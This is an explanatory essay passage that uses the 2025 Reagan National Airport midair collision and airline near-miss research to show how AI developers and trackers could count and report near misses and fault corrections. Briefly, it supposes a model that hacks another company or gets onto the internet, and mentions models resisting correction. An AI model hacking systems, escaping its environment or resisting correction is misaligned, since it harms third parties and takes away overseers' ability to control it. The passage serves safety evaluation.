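Near misses can reveal a danger before the first disaster. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reported in *Deconflict Airplane and Helicopter Traffic* (2025) that the airport had 944,179 commercial take-offs and landings between October 2021 and December 2024. In 15,214 cases, a helicopter and an airliner came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet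 vertically. In 85 of those cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

There were no collisions in those 39 months. By the rule of three, that record alone could rule out only average rates above three collisions per 39 months, or nearly one a year. The 85 very close encounters were a much better warning. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) reports that the aviation regulator had data on repeated close encounters but didn't analyse them sufficiently or act in time.

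Success had also changed how people worked. Controllers relied on helicopter pilots to spot airliners and keep clear of them. Homendy (2026) told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that this practice had worked so often that controllers could find it harder to notice when it failed. One army instructor admitted that he sometimes answered a warning about distant traffic before he had seen the aircraft. Similarly, a long run of successful AI corrections could lead staff to approve fixes without checking them, making the next correction less likely to succeed than the record would suggest.

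Near misses don't always prompt people to improve. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, analysed data on US airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines became safer after accidents, including other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after other near misses. An AI developer might likewise learn from a model that hacks another company but ignore one that gets onto the internet and does no damage. OpenAI may have done better in September 2026, when by one account it paused training after an incident of the second kind.

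Counting near misses also needs care. Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* gives one month's figures for aircraft that came within three seconds of a possible collision on the ground. Atlanta had 21 cases and Memphis had five, but Memphis had far fewer aircraft interactions, so its rate was more than three times as high. Neither airport had a taxiway collision between aircraft that month. Madsen and his colleagues ask whether Atlanta's cases showed danger or skill at moving aircraft close together. For AI, recording what stopped each fault would help. A fault stopped by a planned safeguard that worked as designed is some evidence of skill, but one caught because a reporter happened to test the right app is mostly evidence of luck.

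### Reporting a result

A tracker could report the imagined record of 20 successes like this:

From 2027 to 2029, developers corrected all 20 recorded faults above the minor class, of which 14 were moderate and six were severe. If the severe cases were independent and alike, the 95% upper bound on the rate of failed corrections for severe faults is 39%. No critical faults occurred, so this record provides no direct evidence about correcting them. No model resisted correction. In three cases, somebody outside the company found the fault by chance. All the models were released before July 2029.

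The bound for severe faults is much higher than 14% because it is based on only six cases. Readers who saw only a headline about 20 successes would miss this.

A record of successful corrections becomes weaker evidence when a new generation of AI systems is released. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) recommends recording which versions each safety check covered and marking the check as stale when those versions change. A tracker could similarly start a new count for each generation and show the previous count beside it. Developers would then have a reason to repeat their rollback drills soon after a release.

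The yes-or-no forecasting question for 2027 resolves "yes" if one company removes one dangerous model in time, even if four others fail to. Ten years of "yes" answers would therefore put no upper bound on the failure rate. If the conditional question about severe incidents is annulled every year because none occurred, that is evidence that such incidents are rare, but it doesn't show whether a developer could contain one.
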